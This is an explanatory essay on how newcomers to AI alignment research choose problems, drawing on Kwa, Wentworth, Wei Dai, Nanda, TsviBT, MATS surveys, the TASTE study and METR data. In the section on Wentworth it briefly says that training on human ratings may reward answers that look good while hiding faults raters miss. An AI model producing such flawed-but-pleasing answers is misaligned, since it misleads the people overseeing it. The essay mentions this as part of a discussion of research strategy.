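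Simple arithmetic shows when Kwa's argument works. Suppose the value of a year's work is the importance of the problem multiplied by its tractability, here the fraction of the problem that a year's work would solve. If solving a hard problem is worth 100 and a year's work solves 1% of it, that year is worth 1. If solving an easy problem is worth only 10 but a year's work solves half of it, that year is worth 5.

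- Hard problem: 100 × 0.01 = 1
- Easy problem: 10 × 0.5 = 5

The easy problem is the better choice, although it is only a tenth as important. The hard problem would be the better choice only if the easy one's importance fell below 2, which is 2% of the hard problem's. So when the gap in tractability is this wide, Kwa's argument fails only if the easy problem's importance is near zero. If the easy problem were only three times as tractable, it would need at least a third of the hard problem's importance for the argument to hold.

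Wentworth thinks most of this work has almost no importance, and if he is right, being tractable cannot make it worth doing. He and Kwa could agree on the formula and still disagree about Bob. To resolve that disagreement, they would need to settle how useful research on debate will be with AI far more capable than today's, which is the kind of question Wentworth's post sets aside.

The formula also gives half a solution half the value of a whole one, which may be wrong for a bottleneck problem. Researchers often tell Wentworth that their work could become part of a larger solution. He answers that making a part fit a solution nobody has yet designed is difficult, and that they have not tried to do it.

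The value of working on an easy problem also depends on how many people are already working on it. In the example, if the easy problem is so crowded that another year's work would get only 5% of the way to solving it, its value drops to 0.5, which is less than the value of the hard problem. Kwa's argument is a stronger justification for the first people to take up an easy problem than for the hundredth. A popular list can draw more people to a problem that is already crowded unless it shows who is working on what.

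Another reviewer gave the post +4. They found much of it insightful, including the descriptions of streetlighting and flinching, and thought it would be very important if true. They did not give it +9 because Wentworth seemed to assume that good research must start from the big problem and work backwards. The reviewer argued that people with well-developed curiosity and research taste can do great work on alignment without aiming directly at a solution.

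### When solving a problem might do harm

Wei Dai made a more radical objection in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (November 2025), where he argued that solving a legible problem can make a catastrophe more likely. A legible problem is one that company leaders and policymakers can recognize and understand, so they are unlikely to release a powerful AI until somebody appears to have solved it. They may well release the AI while an illegible problem remains, because they do not know about it or do not understand it.

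Suppose a company is holding back a model until researchers solve a legible problem, which will take four years, while an illegible problem will take five. The company will release the model one year before the illegible problem is solved. If extra researchers join the legible problem and solve it in two years, the company will release the model two years earlier, which is three years before the illegible problem is solved.

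In terms of the formula, Dai thinks some problems may have negative importance, in which case greater tractability makes matters worse. He concludes that the most valuable work is making illegible problems legible, which he considers almost as good as solving them.

The most common objection was that leaders may release the AI anyway. One commenter noted that alignment problems are plainly unsolved now and that nobody in charge is stopping. In 2025, the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the AI company xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot, Grok, had called itself "MechaHitler". Dai replied that his argument still applies to whichever problems would delay a release. This narrows the argument considerably. If leaders would delay a release over only a few problems, such as a model that helps people build biological weapons, work on most other legible problems does not bring the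 release forward.

Dai himself gives a counterargument, which he attributes to Christiano, that legible problems can be prerequisites for less legible ones. For example, training a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers may teach researchers things they will need when AI systems become too capable for people to rate. Dai questions how promising that route is, and asks whether some even less legible problems would be safer and more valuable to work on.

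Wentworth worries instead that the methods people use to make progress on legible problems often make the illegible ones worse. He is not much concerned that the progress itself will give people false confidence and hasten release. His main example of a harmful method is the same training on people's ratings. He did not explain in that exchange how it makes illegible problems worse, but one possible way is that it rewards answers that look good to the raters, including bad answers whose faults they miss, so the faults that remain are harder to find. If so, the harm does not depend on what any company leader decides.

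Whether a problem is legible also depends on the audience. A weakness in a safety test may be obvious to the researchers who study such tests but not to a chief executive. Many entries on a practical list like Hobbhahn's could therefore be illegible in the sense that matters to Dai, even though a newcomer can understand them in an afternoon.

Dai's argument is compatible with making lists, since describing an illegible problem clearly is one way to make it legible. He at first avoided giving examples because he expected readers to dismiss any problem they did not recognise. After enough people asked, he published *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, a list of problems he had spent years trying to explain. One commenter on the original post welcomed more lists of neglected problems, but suspected that many entries would turn out to be neglected for good reason. Dai ends his follow-up by suggesting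 that it may do more good to persuade decision-makers that important problems they cannot see probably exist, and that it is therefore very risky to base a release on the problems they can see. This would not require anyone to agree on the entries.

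## Whether newcomers should choose their own problems

Even a perfect list would leave newcomers working on problems someone else chose. Some experienced researchers think this is right for the first couple of months. Others want newcomers to work out for themselves why alignment is hard before they take up anyone else's problem. There is also a case for letting researchers follow their curiosity, at least once they have some research taste.

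### Borrowing a problem first

Neel Nanda stopped recommending his list of 200 problems in 2024, but he still advises beginners to borrow their first projects. In a September 2025 guide to mechanistic interpretability, he sorts research skills by how quickly people get feedback on them. Running an experiment usually gives feedback within minutes or hours, but it can take weeks to learn whether switching to another line of work was wise, and months to learn whether a project idea was any good. Beginners therefore improve fastest at running experiments, and Nanda advises them to concentrate on that. If they need a good idea first, he tells them to "cheat" by extending a published paper or getting a problem from a mentor.

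He divides the work into stages. Beginners spend at most a month on the basics, which include writing a small language model from scratch. For the next two to four weeks they do mini-projects of one to five days each and expect to throw them away. He suggests, for example, repeating a well-known experiment on how chatbots refuse requests, then extending it. Trying it on another model is easy because the same data can be reused, but applying the method to a concept other than refusal is harder.

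After that, newcomers work in sprints of one or two weeks, moving to a new project after each sprint unless the current one is going very well. They also start to practise choosing problems, for example by spending an hour listing at least twenty ideas and then asking a mentor to rate them. On this timetable, someone working full time works on other people's problems for about two months.

Nanda thinks people mostly learn research taste by predicting how an idea will turn out, seeing what happens and adjusting. A mentor speeds this up by giving them more judgements to learn from. He warns that novices often become confident in their own ideas well before they can recognise bad ones. He doesn't mind if a beginner pursues a doomed idea once or twice, since they learn from seeing it fail, but a beginner's conviction is a poor reason to spend a year on something.

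He also worries about people who never start. One reader replied that they kept finding articles telling them to do something else, and learnt much less than they would have by just trying something.

Newcomers who borrow from old papers also risk taking up topics the field has left behind. Nanda no longer recommends studying toy models trained on tasks like arithmetic, which made up a category of his 2022 list. He leaves this warning until after the mini-projects, because novelty doesn't matter when the aim is practice. He still sees a use for lists and links to a newer one he helped write.

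### Starting from the central difficulty

*Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* (TsviBT, 2025) gives nearly the opposite advice. (AGI is AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking.) TsviBT had spent about ten years on what he considers the hard part of the problem. He argues that newcomers already defer to others on many questions without noticing, and that deference does the most harm on background assumptions, because these determine which questions a person investigates. People often go for years without questioning such an assumption, and by then they have built a research career on it. If he is right, spending two months on problems chosen by others could set a newcomer back by more than two months, since they would also pick up the field's ideas about what is worth doing.

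TsviBT wants newcomers to learn what other people have found while continuing to doubt their starting points. But he suggests reading little beyond some of Eliezer Yudkowsky's less mathematical writing, because he thinks "there's no list" of the field's important problems and the field has never managed to state them well.

Instead he recommends that newcomers take a complete proposal for building a safe and useful AI and try to find the fundamental reason it cannot work. After doing this for about five proposals, they come up with one or two of their own and find the fundamental flaws in those as well. He prefers complete proposals to single components because the designer of a component can always leave the difficulty to another part of the system.

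Looking for fatal flaws in research ideas partly addresses Nanda's point about slow feedback, because a newcomer can find a flaw by argument in an afternoon instead of waiting months for a project to fail. But nobody checks the argument, so a novice may miss the flaw or reject an idea that would have worked, and learn the wrong lesson either way.

A physics PhD student got similar advice in the comments on Wentworth's 2024 post. The student wanted to help with alignment but had no research ideas, and feared that a programme like MATS would lead to streetlighting. One reply suggested thinking about minds and AI from scratch with the tools of physics, and looking at the existing field as an anthropologist might look at aliens. Another recommended MATS anyway, because even if the project was useless, the student would meet people who could defend different lines of research, and could stop streetlighting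 afterwards.

TsviBT disagreed with the second reply. He thought such a project would use up the student's motivation, and that the people around the student would keep pushing them towards fundable work after the project ended. He suggested that the student could start thinking about the real problem straight away for $30,000 a year. A defender of MATS answered that mentors and critical peers are extremely valuable to a new researcher, but agreed that participants should not have to compete for grants so early.

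TsviBT warns that people who work on these problems can expect less funding and fewer jobs, mentors and collaborators, so he tells them to keep a way out. He wrote the advice in a day and offers no evidence for it. He doesn't think most people should try, because he considers it more important to stop companies from building more capable AI. His advice seems best suited to somebody with savings or a secure position, and he says it is not for people who are mainly looking for a job.

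### Following curiosity

Experienced researchers often have good intuitions that they cannot fully explain, and these affect which problems interest them. If they had to justify every project by explaining how it would lead to safe AI, they would give up some good ones whose use nobody can yet see. They may also work harder on questions they care about.

This argument depends on the researcher already having good research taste. Nanda encourages beginners to practise following their curiosity, but warns that it will often mislead them at first. A beginner may find a puzzle interesting partly because it is quick to solve, which is how streetlighting, the habit of choosing tractable problems over important ones, starts.

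An experimental researcher who had recommended building on existing work later explained that they thought several existing lines of research were promising but short of people, so one fast worker might double the amount of good work on one of them. They said that anyone who found those lines unpromising should ignore the advice. They suspected the disagreement was partly about whether alignment needs new ideas more than it needs people to carry out the ideas it has, which newcomers are badly placed to judge.

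### A group that chose for itself

Wentworth has tried letting newcomers choose their own problems. In *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects* (2022), he told junior researchers that the most important principle for most of them was to work on the field's biggest problems. He expected that anyone not already convinced would have to learn this the hard way, as he had.

Three newcomers he mentored at MATS described their first three weeks. Garrett, Chu and Johannes, in *How (not) to choose a research project*, began by writing "alignment" at the top of a whiteboard. Below it they wrote the problems that make alignment hard, then the problems that make each of those hard, and so on. Many branches ended in a concept that nobody could define precisely, such as agency. Their first project was therefore to find a general method for turning intuitive concepts into mathematics, starting with simple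 ones like roundness. Wentworth called it the best he had heard yet. They dropped it after reading a book on probability theory and talking to another researcher. (It was among the first projects in the cohort that Wentworth had looked at, and the others were worse.)

Their second project was a better version of information theory. Yudkowsky asked for a concrete example of how it would solve alignment, and they didn't have one. For their third, they decided to study how a language model's parameters change when developers train it by rewarding good results, since this training seems to make it behave more like an agent. A commenter doubted that they could separate changes in agency from changes in ability or goals, and suggested using a much smaller model.

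The group had avoided existing research so that it would not limit their thinking, but they later concluded that they should have drawn one tree of problems before reading it and another afterwards. They had also tried to identify the single most important problem, but couldn't without having done any research. They now thought it better to collect several very important problems and work on whichever one they had a clever idea for. They also found that their first two projects had offered few ways to check by experiment whether they were on track.

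This supports Nanda's view that novices misjudge their own ideas, but it doesn't show that these newcomers should have borrowed one. They abandoned two weak projects within three weeks, so they lost little time, and they thought they understood alignment better after each one. But they could put their ideas to Wentworth, Yudkowsky and others, and a newcomer working alone might have spent months on the first project. They also wrote their account too early to show whether the third project succeeded.

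There is even less evidence about people who borrow problems. A commenter on an open letter to MATS said that people very often took their projects from Nanda's list, and often did them to build skills. That is one person's impression, and nobody seems to have tracked whether these people later chose better problems than people who started with their own.

### What employers ask for

Borrowing problems seems to suit the job market. In early 2024, MATS interviewed 31 senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and others about the people they needed. Most organisations wanted what MATS called Iterators, people who are good at running experiments and learning quickly from the results. Few wanted Connectors, whose original ideas link theory with experiment. One interviewer said many people asked for something like 50 more Iterators, 10 managers for them and one or two Connectors.

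However, employers' needs are weak evidence about which problems matter. Most small organisations had formed around one Connector's idea and wanted people to carry it out. One reader compared the question to asking a company how many chief executives it wants. Wentworth's selection model also predicts this demand, because the organisations that get visible results will have the money to hire.

In late 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They still strongly preferred Iterators, but most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the everyday experimental work. By late 2025 MATS was using "Connector" for someone who creates an entirely new research paradigm, so these interviews are not quite comparable with those from 2024. MATS calls the later results impressions rather than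 a quantitative study, and had not formally checked how well its 2024 findings had held up. If the forecast is right, newcomers will need to learn how to choose problems sooner than the 2024 interviews suggested.

### How far experts agree

Relying on an expert's judgement is safer if other experts would have made the same choice. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton measured how often AI safety researchers agree about research proposals, mainly to test whether AI models can judge them too. They recruited ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience. The AI model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 research questions. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and recorded how confident they were. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

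To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues took two proposals that one researcher had ranked and checked whether researchers from the other discussion pair ranked them in the same order. Random rankings would agree about half the time.

| Preferences compared | Comparisons | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Before discussion, any confidence | 370 | 53% |
| After discussion, any confidence | 353 | 49% |
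| After discussion, strong confidence only | 65 | 68% |
| Final set, filtered further | 85 | 77% |

For the final set, they kept a pair only if one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals after discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, because one would otherwise have appeared in 40 of the 166. This left 92 pairs, of which they could check 85. The 77% is therefore the agreement rate for pairs where at least one researcher saw a clear difference. Across all the proposals, the researchers agreed barely more often than they would have by chance.

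In 17% of cases, the disagreement came from one researcher carelessly misreading the proposal. More careful reading would not settle the 23% that came from different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would work in new settings, or the 21% that came from giving different weight to importance, tractability and novelty.

A list-maker could mark the entries they feel strongly about, as Nanda did with his stars. In this study, strong confidence was informative only after discussion, so it would help to discuss the entries with another researcher first. Someone who learns taste from a single mentor will probably also learn that mentor's particular preferences.

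The study probably understates how much a beginner gains by borrowing a problem. Baig and colleagues had screened the proposals over several rounds, which would have removed many of the bad ones. Experts may find it much easier to agree that a beginner's first idea is hopeless than to agree on which of two reasonable proposals is better. But experts can agree and still be wrong, and ten researchers, some with only six months' experience, may not represent the field.

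### Small problems and AI agents

AI agents can now do many of the small, well-specified problems that suit beginners. According to MATS Research, by late 2025 teams were moving towards agents that build entire software features on their own. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports fast progress in the abilities that matter for AI research. METR, which tests what AI models can do, estimates the length of task a model can complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In METR's original results, that length doubled every four months, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that exponential growth has continued for some abilities.

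The exact length of the tasks AI agents can complete is less certain than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's method and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human completion times, as large as the usual difference between people, would change the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is about five months of progress if they double every four months. Nanda's mini-projects take one to five days, and at the same rate, agents that can manage a one-day project should manage a five-day one about nine months later.

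Models do much worse when a task calls for judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. In the *TASTE* study, the best model tested, Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time, and the others did no better than chance. A beginner who asks a model to choose their project will therefore get weak advice, though the model could probably do much of the coding.

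Beginners can still learn from a problem that an AI agent could solve faster, or that somebody has already solved, but they learn less if they hand the work to the agent. Nanda encourages beginners to use AI heavily as a tutor, but tells them not to copy its code while working through tutorials.

AI agents might also help newcomers learn to choose problems. Feedback on ideas is slow partly because a beginner needs weeks to try one out. If an agent can run the experiment in a day, the beginner can test many more ideas in their first few months and find out sooner which ones were bad.

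But newcomers would need to be able to spot the AI agent's mistakes. Interviewees told MATS that experienced engineers notice badly designed AI code and correct it, while junior ones often accept it. A newcomer who can't spot a faulty experiment might abandon a good idea because of a bug. Nanda advises rewriting the key experiments by hand before publishing if AI wrote most of the code.
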